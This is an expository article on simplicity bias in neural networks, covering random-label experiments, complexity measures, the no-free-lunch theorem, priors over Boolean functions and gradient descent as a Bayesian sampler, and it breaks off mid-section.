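# Simplicity bias in neural networks: general complexity penalties and task-relative simplicity

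## Why training data does not settle what a network learns

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn a relatively simple function when many functions would fit their training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Networks often have enough weights to match the same examples with a vast number of different functions, which give different outputs for inputs that are not among the examples. Researchers disagree about why training produces some of these functions rather than others. One account is that networks have a general penalty on complexity that is the same for every task. The rival account is that what counts as simple, or whether simplicity helps, depends on the task, the data and what the network has already learned.

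The functions that fit a set of training data can be counted in a small case, such as Boolean functions of seven inputs, which read seven bits and return one. Seven bits form $2^7 = 128$ patterns, so each function is a table of 128 answers. If a learner is given the correct answers, or labels, for 64 of the patterns, each of the other 64 answers can still be 0 or 1. That leaves $2^{64}$ functions, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, that agree on every example and differ elsewhere. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used this set-up to compare trained networks with a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit. The random learner does no better than coin flips on the remaining 64 patterns, because only about 83 million of the $2^{64}$ functions, roughly one in 220 billion, get six or fewer of those patterns wrong. The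 networks did clearly better than coin flips when the correct table was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

The 64 labelled patterns are the training set. A function's training error is the share of these patterns it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among patterns held back from training. A learner interpolates the data if it reaches zero training error. All $2^{64}$ candidates interpolate the data, so the data cannot determine which one the learner chooses. Whatever does determine the choice is the learner's inductive bias. It can come from the architecture (how the network's weights are wired together), the starting weights, the training procedure or an explicit penalty. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias that favours functions with low complexity under some stated measure.

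Test error on inputs like the training data does not measure how a network behaves on other inputs. In the same table, suppose the 64 training patterns are exactly those whose first bit is 0, and the test patterns also come from that half. A network that has learned this half will pass every such test, but all $2^{64}$ ways of completing the other half remain possible. One completion ignores the first bit, and another flips the answer whenever that bit is 1. Behaviour on inputs from a different distribution than the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. The same problem occurs in practice, though less starkly. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and then tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer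 failed completely on the longer sequences.

### The random-label experiment

For a long time, a respectable answer to the counting problem was that networks are not really able to learn all those functions. Statistical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If a learner can only return functions from a low-capacity class, then with enough examples its training error is probably close to its error on new inputs from the same distribution, so a good fit is unlikely to be a fluke. On this explanation, networks generalise because something confines them to such a class, perhaps the architecture or the regularisers that practitioners add to limit complexity.

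Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They kept the training images but replaced every label with a class drawn at random. Then they trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The random labels have no connection to the images, so no learner can expect to beat 10% on the test images.

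The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit even random labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network, got 100% of the random training labels right and 9.78% of the test labels. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, and up to 89% on the test images. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks still reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks again fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the fraction.

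They also switched off the regularisers. Weight decay shrinks weights by adding a training penalty, which in its basic form is proportional to the sum of their squares. Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images, here random crops. Training accuracy was above 99% throughout. Test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network | Weights | Crops and weight decay | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels, neither |
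| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | not run | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | not run | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

Weight decay alone changes these figures by about a percentage point at most. With crops on, Inception did slightly better without it, at 89.31%. The architecture matters far more. Inception and the three-layer network have similar numbers of weights and both fit the training set perfectly, yet without any regulariser their test accuracy differs by 33 points. That gap comes from inductive bias, which cannot be inferred from the weight count or the training error.

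The experiments used dropout, which masks random parts of a layer's output during training, only on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 77.84% accuracy on the test images with augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone, 67.18% with weight decay alone and 59.80% with none of the three. Guessing would give 0.1%. No run with true labels isolated dropout's effect, so its separate contribution is unknown. On random labels, the network fitted 95.20% of the training set with the regularisers off and still fitted 91.18% with dropout and weight decay on.

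Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for good generalisation. Their CIFAR-10 results support this better than their ImageNet results, where accuracy fell by eighteen points without regularisation. There was also one network that did not memorise random labels, since AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay. Still, the ImageNet network classified 60% of images correctly among a thousand classes with every regulariser off, so something other than explicit regularisation must explain why it generalised.

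### Why limited capacity is not the explanation

Rademacher complexity is the measure of capacity that lies closest to the experiment. Give each of $n$ training inputs $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that matches those labels best, and average over labellings:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{\sigma}{\mathrm{average}}\ \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\ \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

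If the value is near 0, training error is a good guide to error on new inputs for every function in the class. Networks that fit random labels have a value near 1, where the theory gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also showed by construction that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of dimension $d$. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

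The random-label results also rule out the possibility that training reaches only a low-capacity subset of the functions the weights could express. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. If the reachable class had low capacity, training error and test error would have to stay close together on any labels, including random ones. Random labels force the test error up to about 90%, so the training error should also have been near 90%, but it was zero. The theory is still correct, since its guarantees only covered classes of low capacity, but it no longer explains why these networks work.

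Some researchers think the surprise was overdone. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, an older statistical model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions, reproduces the result on partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. He also points to bounds that do not depend on the size of the class at all. Choose a probability $P(h)$ for every function before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error $R(h)$ on new inputs and the training error $\hat{R}(h)$ satisfy

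$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Suppose $P(h)$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe $h$. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically needs about 166,000 bits, which makes the square root exceed 1 and the bound vacuous. A function that needs 10,000 bits gets a bound of about 0.26 above its training error. The formula therefore distinguishes the random-label network from the true-label one, which capacity could not do. The bound does not depend on the size of the class, but it is useful only if $P$ was high for the function that training found, so we still have to explain how the learner ranks the functions in the class.

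### Measures of simplicity

A simplicity bias is a ranking by complexity, and there are several complexities to choose from.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that computes $f$ on a chosen universal machine $U$:

$$K(f) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = f\}$$

Using a different machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $f$. This constant matters little for large objects, but for small ones it can exceed the differences being compared. No algorithm can compute $K$, so experiments use proxies. Mingard and colleagues write the table of a seven-bit function as a string of 128 bits and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. Few functions are simple under this measure. At most one in 134 million strings of 128 bits has a program of 100 bits or fewer.

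Minimum description length (MDL) also counts the cost of the errors. In its two-part form the rule is to choose the hypothesis $h$ that minimises the bits for $h$ plus the bits for the data $D$ given $h$:

$$L(D) = \min_h \left[L(h) + L(D \mid h)\right]$$

Suppose a crude rule takes 20 bits to describe and gets 90% of two-way labels right, while an exact rule takes 500 bits. Correcting the crude rule's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the exact rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than roughly 1,020 examples.

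The weight norm attaches to the weights $w_i$ rather than to the function they compute:

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$$

Weight decay explicitly penalises the norm of a network's weights. In linear models, training can favour a small norm even without an explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. If it starts from zero, it arrives at the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. Zhang and colleagues derived this result, but they also found a reason to doubt that a smaller norm means better generalisation. A minimum-norm model of handwritten digits had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The comparison is not quite fair because the two norms belong to weights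 on different inputs, but that is itself a problem for the measure, since it ranks functions only relative to a way of representing the inputs.

Polynomial degree and frequency treat slowly varying functions as simple. Wilson's example is a polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ with a penalty that grows with the power $j$:

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Such a model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, even if it has 150 powers available, but it can also fit pure noise. If we replace the powers $x^j$ with waves of frequency $j$, the penalty applies to frequency instead.

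These measures can give very different results for the same function. The parity of seven bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A one-line program computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But parity has the highest possible degree when written as a polynomial, because it is the product of all seven inputs when the bits are coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The claim that networks learn simple functions can therefore be true under one measure and false under another, so it means little without a named measure.

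### The no-free-lunch theorem

No ranking is good for every task, whichever measure one picks. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer established the no-free-lunch theorem: every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set, averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs with each counted equally. With two labels, that error is one half.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. For someone who has tasted six kinds, there are four possible combinations of outcomes for the other two. Any prediction is right about both in one of the four cases, about one of them in two cases, and about neither in one. The same holds for the seven-bit table. A learner that takes the shortest program consistent with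 the examples predicts better than a coin flip on some completions and worse on others, but averaged over all $2^{64}$ completions it does equally well. So does a learner that takes the most complicated function available.

Performance therefore depends on the fit between learner and task. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learning algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. In effect, one vector describes the learner's guesses and the other describes which targets are likely.

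Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the theorem's equal weighting of every table. If all tables are equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so the theorem in effect assumes that learning is impossible. They still accept the more modest conclusion that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds everywhere, so each one needs an inductive bias.

That leaves room for a single bias that works on every task anyone cares about. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for such a bias because interesting problems have structure, meaning that short programs can describe them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add evidence from real data and real networks. They turned tables of data, such as records of advertising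 clicks and airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks compressed the labels well enough to yield meaningful bounds on test error, even though the images had no spatial structure for a vision network to exploit. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gives higher probability to number sequences that short expressions can generate, and that untrained language models with random weights do the same.

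This is decent evidence that one bias can serve quite different domains. It does not show that the bias serves all of them, and it depends on a premise about which tasks people meet. (Sterkenburg and colleagues press the point further, since they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation without such a premise.)

### Three claims about the ranking

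The two accounts of simplicity bias are easy to confuse because each mixes a claim about what networks learn with a claim about whether it is the right thing to learn. It helps to separate three statements:

- (a) The learner ranks functions the same way on every task.
- (b) The ranking is fixed, but it helps only on tasks that match it.
- (c) The ranking itself changes with the data or with earlier training.

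Claim (a) is the global account. A global complexity penalty is a single ranking of functions, fixed before anyone knows the task, that should predict what networks learn on every task. Claims (b) and (c) are the weaker and stronger forms of the task-relative account.

Claim (b) keeps the fixed ranking of (a) and limits only its usefulness, so showing that simplicity bias hurts on some task supports (b) without refuting (a). Much of the published criticism of simplicity bias is of this kind. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the bias of standard networks is near-optimal for image classification but inadequate for several other tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a paper on learning parities from noisy examples, cites a result that transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that researchers can construct noisy data sets on which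 they fail. Both findings are compatible with (a). If a transformer misses a noisy parity because training settled on something simpler, that failure is what we would expect from a global penalty. Teney and colleagues also found, in their 2026 experiments on copying, arithmetic and other small algorithmic problems, that different architectures suit different tasks. This doesn't refute (a) either, because each architecture may still have its own fixed ranking.

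Claim (c) does contradict (a), but it is harder to establish than it looks, because a fixed ranking can also explain why networks often learn one function from a small data set and another from a large one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives such an explanation. In its theory, the learner behaves like a two-part compressor. It uses simple shortcuts (features that predict the labels in training but stop predicting them when conditions change) while data are scarce, and more complex features once these save enough bits on the labels. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks followed the sequence of solutions that the theory predicts. The 20-bit and 500-bit rules above work in the same way, since the length of each description doesn't depend on the number of examples. Those two rules also fit the data unequally well, whereas inductive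 bias concerns the choice among functions that fit equally well.

A cleaner test of (c) would use one architecture and one training set that two rules fit perfectly. One copy of the network would start from random weights, and another would start from weights already trained on something else. If the copies learned different rules, earlier training would have changed the ranking. A defender of (a) could respond by replacing $K(f)$ with the conditional complexity $K(f \mid e)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $f$ when given the earlier training data $e$ as input. One fixed measure then gives a different ranking for each training history. This response is legitimate, but predicting what the network will learn now requires knowing its history as well as the complexity of the candidate functions, which is most of what (c) asserts.

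## Randomly initialised networks on Boolean functions

Some of the best evidence for a global complexity penalty comes from untrained networks. A network with random weights already computes some function. If random weights produce certain functions far more often than others, then the architecture is biased towards those functions before any training, which is what claim (a) requires.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured such a ranking for the Boolean functions of seven inputs. The parameter-function map of their title is the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes:

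$$M:\ \theta \mapsto f_\theta, \qquad \theta \in \mathbb{R}^p, \quad f_\theta \in \{0,1\}^{128}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the network's $p$ weights and $f_\theta$ is the table of 128 answers. Many settings of the weights give the same table. The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that random weights give the table $f$, so it measures how much of the weight space produces $f$. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(f)$ for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, about 2,000 weights in all. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and counted how often each table came up.

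Some tables came up many times in the 100 million draws. If all $2^{128}$ tables were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be below one in $10^{22}$. The network also had enough capacity to represent typical tables. When Valle Pérez and colleagues picked 1,000 tables uniformly at random and trained the network on each, it reproduced every one.

The common tables were simple ones. The measure of simplicity was a Lempel-Ziv count, which reads the 128-bit string from one end and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns, or words, that it meets. If $N_\rightarrow$ and $N_\leftarrow$ are the numbers of words found reading forwards and backwards, the complexity is

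$$\tilde{K}(f) = \log_2 128 \times \frac{N_\rightarrow + N_\leftarrow}{2}$$

The two constant tables (all 0s and all 1s) get the minimum value of 7 by definition, and the most irregular strings reach about 179. A string of 128 bits never needs a program much longer than 128 bits, so the proxy overstates the complexity of the most irregular strings. The correlation with $P(f)$ also appeared under quite different complexity measures, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

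### The bound and its source

Valle Pérez and colleagues summarised the pattern with an upper bound:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map and on the complexity measure, but not on $f$. For this network the fit gave $a \approx 0.38$ and $b \approx 0$, so a table of complexity 100 has a probability of at most $2^{-38}$, about one in 275 billion.

The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal machine $U$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the probability $P_U(x)$ of an output $x$ is the sum over all programs that produce it. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the shortest program accounts for most of this sum, up to a constant $c$ that does not depend on $x$:

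$$2^{-K(x)} \le P_U(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$. The right-hand inequality is surprising because it means that no output can become common merely by having a huge number of long programs.

A neural network is not a universal machine, so Levin's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker version for other input-output maps, which requires, among other conditions, that the map have a short description compared with its outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that network architectures meet this condition. They concede that the argument isn't fully rigorous for short strings and computable proxies, so its support is mostly empirical.

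The weaker version keeps only the upper bound from Levin's result, so it limits how common a complex function can be but does not guarantee that a simple function is common. The bound is also very loose for most functions. With $a = 0.38$, it allows every table a probability of at least $2^{-68}$, which would give the $2^{128}$ tables a total probability of $2^{60}$ instead of 1. Most of the complex tables must therefore be far rarer than the bound allows, and we need a separate measurement to learn how complex a typical random network is.

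### Changing the strength of the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained their network on half of the patterns and found that it beat the unbiased learner, which picks at random among the tables that fit, except on targets close to maximum complexity. This did not show that the network generalised because of its simplicity bias, since any of its many other properties might have been responsible.

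Mingard, Rees and colleagues closed much of this gap in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the *Nature Communications* version of their seven-bit study. They changed the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture the same. Their networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units each and used the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve whose width was proportional to a number $\sigma_w$, which they varied from 1 to 8.

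When $\sigma_w$ is small, signals from different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. When $\sigma_w$ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until two nearly identical inputs give unrelated outputs. This is the chaotic regime. For tanh networks without constant offsets, the border is at $\sigma_w = 1$. Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove in their *Supplementary Information* that in the limit of infinite width, depth and $\sigma_w$, the bias disappears and all $2^{128}$ tables become equally likely. The network at $\sigma_w = 1$ is more realistic because its prior is almost the same as that of networks using ReLU, a much more common activation.

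For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random initialisations. They trained each network on 64 patterns until the training error reached zero, then measured its error on the other 64.

| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | What it typically learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly biased network ($\sigma_w = 1$) | Lowest error | Poor | Functions simpler than the target |
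| Weakly biased network ($\sigma_w = 8$) | Much higher error | Poor | Functions more complex than the target |
| Unbiased learner | 50% error | 50% error | Functions near maximum complexity |

The two networks have the same architecture, training data and training procedure, so the difference on simple targets must come from the scale of the initial weights. That scale could act through the prior, but it could also affect training in other ways. ReLU networks provide a control, since their prior hardly changes with $\sigma_w$. With the cross-entropy loss used in the main experiments, changing $\sigma_w$ made little difference to how ReLU networks generalised, as the prior explanation predicts. With a squared-error loss, however, a large $\sigma_w$ made them generalise badly even though their prior had hardly changed. The prior is a good explanation of the main result, but weight scale can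 also harm generalisation in other ways.

Mingard and colleagues also compared this soft preference for simplicity with a hard limit. They discarded every function above a maximum complexity and measured the error of the rest, now with 100 training patterns. The unbiased learner's error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and it grew linearly as the limit rose. The limit hardly affected the strongly biased network once it exceeded the target's complexity. In 10,000 samples, this network never found a function with complexity above about 70, whereas all those found by the weakly biased network were at about 70 or higher.

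### Why a weaker bias fails

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased network, with $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest tables are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average table. The network nevertheless behaves almost as if it had no bias, because there are so many complex functions.

There are roughly $2^K$ functions with complexity $K$, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs. To find the probability $P(K)$ that a random network has complexity $K$, we multiply this number by the typical probability of one such function. If $P(f)$ is about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel:

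$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-K} = 1 \quad \text{(up to normalisation)}$$

Every level of complexity is therefore about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat $P(K)$ at $\sigma_w = 1$. A flat $P(K)$ requires a steeper bias than the fitted $a$ of 0.38, but the two are consistent because the fit describes the most probable functions at each complexity rather than the typical ones.

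Now suppose the bias is a little weaker, with $P(f)$ proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Then

$$P(K) \propto 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ratio is about $10^{15}$.

The same calculation applies to the real network at $\sigma_w = 8$. Other tables outnumber the two constant ones by about $2^{127}$ to one, so even with an advantage of $10^{25}$, or about $2^{83}$, a constant table comes up only about once in $2^{44}$ draws (18 trillion). At $\sigma_w = 1$, the prior roughly follows a curve on which the most common table comes up once in 89 draws.

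The claim that "networks prefer simple functions" is therefore too vague to explain generalisation. Both networks assign a higher probability to a simple function than to a complex one, but only one network has a bias strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. A flat $P(K)$ means that simple functions get a reasonable share of the total probability, not that a random network is usually simple. When a simple function fits the training data, it then has a good chance against the enormous number of complex functions that also fit.

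### Predicting the trained network

If training picks functions roughly in proportion to the prior, among those that fit the data, then the prior should predict what trained networks learn. (How closely gradient descent follows this rule is the subject of the next section.) Given a training set $S$, Bayes' rule takes a very simple form here:

$$P(f \mid S) = \begin{cases} P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits every example in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

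$P(S)$ is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit the training data, which is the probability that a network with random weights gets every training label right. Conditioning on the data rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest as they were in the prior.

It is useful to average over training sets of size $m$. A function that gets a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all the patterns wrong fits a random training set with probability of about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. For $m = 64$, a function with one wrong answer in 128 survives about 60% of the time, while a function that is wrong on a quarter of the patterns survives about once in 100 million. Grouping functions by complexity gives the prediction

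$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K) \times \left\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \right\rangle_K$$

where the second factor is the likelihood, averaged over the five functions of complexity $K$ that agree best with the target. This factor depends on the target but not on the network. As $m$ grows it becomes more sharply peaked around the target's own complexity. $P(K)$ depends on the network but not on the target.

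Mingard and colleagues multiplied the two factors for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$, and compared the results with the complexities of functions that trained networks had learned. The predictions were good though not exact. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide, averaged 2.26 between the two trained networks, and 0.27 and 0.28 between each network and its prediction. A referee had asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between prediction and observation, but the t-tests in the Supplementary Information showed that the means almost certainly differed in all but two cases.

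This is still impressive for such a crude approximation. It treats all the prior probability at a given complexity as though it belonged to the five best functions there, even though most functions at high complexity agree with the target only about half the time. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five changed the result little, but Mingard and colleagues have no derivation explaining why the approximation works so well.

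$P(S)$ also gives a number for how well a network suits a task. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem by David McAllester that resembles the earlier bound on test error, but with $P(S)$ in place of the probability of a single function:

$$\text{expected error} \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln m + 1}{m}$$

For the unbiased learner, $P(S)$ is $2^{-64}$ whatever the 64 labels are. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is then 0.89, which is useless. If random weights fit the labels once in a million draws, the bound falls to 0.41. $P(S)$ depends on both the network and the labels, so the same network can have a high $P(S)$ on one task and a tiny one on another.

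### Are seven bits enough?

One referee, in the *Peer Review File*, called a ten-layer network on seven Boolean inputs "extremely unrealistic" and thought the paper's title should be limited to that setting. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from a similarly simple model, and that their network can overfit because it can express all $2^{128}$ truth tables. They also obtained similar results from Gaussian processes, which describe networks of infinite width.

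That reply addresses width better than it addresses realistic data. To study realistic data, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Error on new images increased with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage. The Boolean experiments showed the same trends. But the image experiments required a different measure of complexity, which estimates how often a nearby image gets a different label, and the systems were too large to calculate the likelihoods. The image results are therefore consistent with the Boolean account but do not test its central prediction.

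### Targets on which the bias does not help

The strongly biased network loses its advantage as targets become more complex. This is direct support for claim (b): the ranking stays the same, and its usefulness depends on the target. (The experiment cannot test claim (c), because every network starts from fresh random weights and so has no earlier training that could change the ranking.)

The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that gains on simple targets come with losses on others, but the average loss can be tiny. If a network made no errors on the small fraction of tables with programs of 100 bits or fewer, its average error on the rest would have to rise from 50% to only about 50.0000004%. A defender of a global simplicity bias can reasonably argue that nobody wants to learn a random table.

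Parity is harder to dismiss because people use it, for instance to detect errors in stored data. A one-line program computes parity, so it should be among the easy functions if networks are biased towards short programs as such.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the parity of five bits, using 16 of the 32 patterns, and the network with a strong simplicity bias did worse than chance on the rest. More data helped, at least in the seven-bit case, where networks generalised well from 100 of the 128 patterns. Networks can therefore learn parity, but only when trained on most of the patterns.

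Two-bit parity is a problem even before training. With five inputs, the string 0011 repeated eight times is the function that copies the fourth bit. The string 1001 repeated eight times is the function that is 1 when the fourth and fifth bits are equal, which is two-bit parity with the output reversed. The two strings look about equally simple, and networks had no trouble with the first. But the second never appeared in 100 million random draws, and trained networks generalised less well on it. The sample is too small to show that this function is rarer than the average five-bit function, which has a probability of about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, but it does show that the function is far less likely than the bound allows. Parity on all five bits is presumably no more likely to appear.

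### Sensitivity and the length of logical formulas

A different measure, sensitivity, accounts for these cases much better. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits that change the answer when flipped, averaged over all inputs:

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i : f(x) \ne f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\}$$

A constant function has sensitivity 0. Copying one bit has sensitivity 1, comparing two bits has sensitivity 2, and a random function of seven bits averages 3.5. Parity of seven bits has sensitivity 7, the maximum, since flipping any bit flips the answer.

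This suggests why a network might do worse than chance on parity. The nearest neighbours of a held-out pattern differ from it in one bit, so they all have the opposite label. A learner biased towards giving neighbouring patterns the same label will predict the wrong label from its training examples, while a learner with no bias would be right half the time.

There is also evidence of a low-sensitivity bias in networks other than those in these experiments. Mingard and colleagues review a theoretical analysis by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, which found that random fully connected networks compute functions much less sensitive to their inputs than random functions are. They also describe similar findings by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues for transformers and for LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues found that sensitivity correlated well with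 other measures of complexity. Because of this correlation, the choice of measure can seem unimportant across a large sample of functions. We need exceptions to the correlation, such as parity, to tell the measures apart.

The doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) proposes a measure closer to how a network is built. It proves that each network in a simplified model with discrete weights corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a set of conditions joined by "and". In this model, a function's prior falls exponentially with the length of its shortest such formula, and functions that need long formulas are not learnable. Copying a bit takes one condition, and comparing two bits takes two clauses of two conditions each. Parity of seven bits takes 64 clauses of seven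 conditions each, because any two of the 64 odd patterns differ in more than one bit, so no clause can cover more than one of them. Parity is therefore maximally complex under this measure, even though a one-line program can compute it.

The Kolmogorov reading holds in only one direction. Functions without a short description are rare under random weights, but some functions with a short description are rare too. Mingard and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist and argue that their total probability is small, because they come from unusually simple settings of the weights, which are few. This is a good answer to the question of what random networks compute, but a weaker one to the question of what networks can learn easily. The tasks people want computed don't follow the distribution of functions that random networks produce, and counting or checking tasks like parity may be common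 among them.

One could also keep the Kolmogorov reading by choosing a reference machine on which parity needs a long program, since the choice of machine matters enough for 128-bit tables to allow this. But the resulting complexity ranking would be based on the network's behaviour, so it couldn't be used to predict that behaviour.

None of this refutes claim (a). Rankings by sensitivity or formula length are fixed before the task, just like a ranking by program length, and $P(f)$ also gives such a ranking for any given architecture and weight scale. The parity results show that the ranking is more specific than "simple first" and can place a function with a very short description low.

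## Random sampling of weights compared with gradient descent

The prior over functions describes networks with random weights, but people use trained networks, and training could add other biases. Training might tend to produce simple functions because they occupy more of the weight space, in which case the bias comes from the architecture, or because gradient descent itself favours them, in which case it comes from the optimiser.

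The effects of the optimiser and the architecture can be separated using a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits every training example. On a training set $S$ it returns the function $f$ with probability $P(f \mid S)$, which is the prior restricted to the functions that fit. Any advantage in generalisation that gradient descent has over Guess and Check must therefore come from the optimiser. If Guess and Check itself generalises better than a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit, that advantage comes from the architecture together with the distribution of the random weights.

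*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. An optimiser would then generalise well because it is more likely to land in the larger region. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think this is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which training reaches each low-loss region about as often as its volume would suggest but may favour some points within a region over others.

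The strong version would strongly support claim (a), because the functions that fit the training set would keep their ranking from the prior. An optimiser with its own bias might not preserve that ranking. It could be more likely to find $f$ than $g$ on one training set and less likely on another, even if both functions fit both sets.

### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities function by function. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as even or odd. The training set had 10,000 images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$ possible functions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. They trained a million networks from different random weights, stopped each one after the first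 pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

Guess and Check would take far too long on 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated $P(f \mid S)$ by drawing a million samples from the infinite-width Gaussian process for the same architecture.

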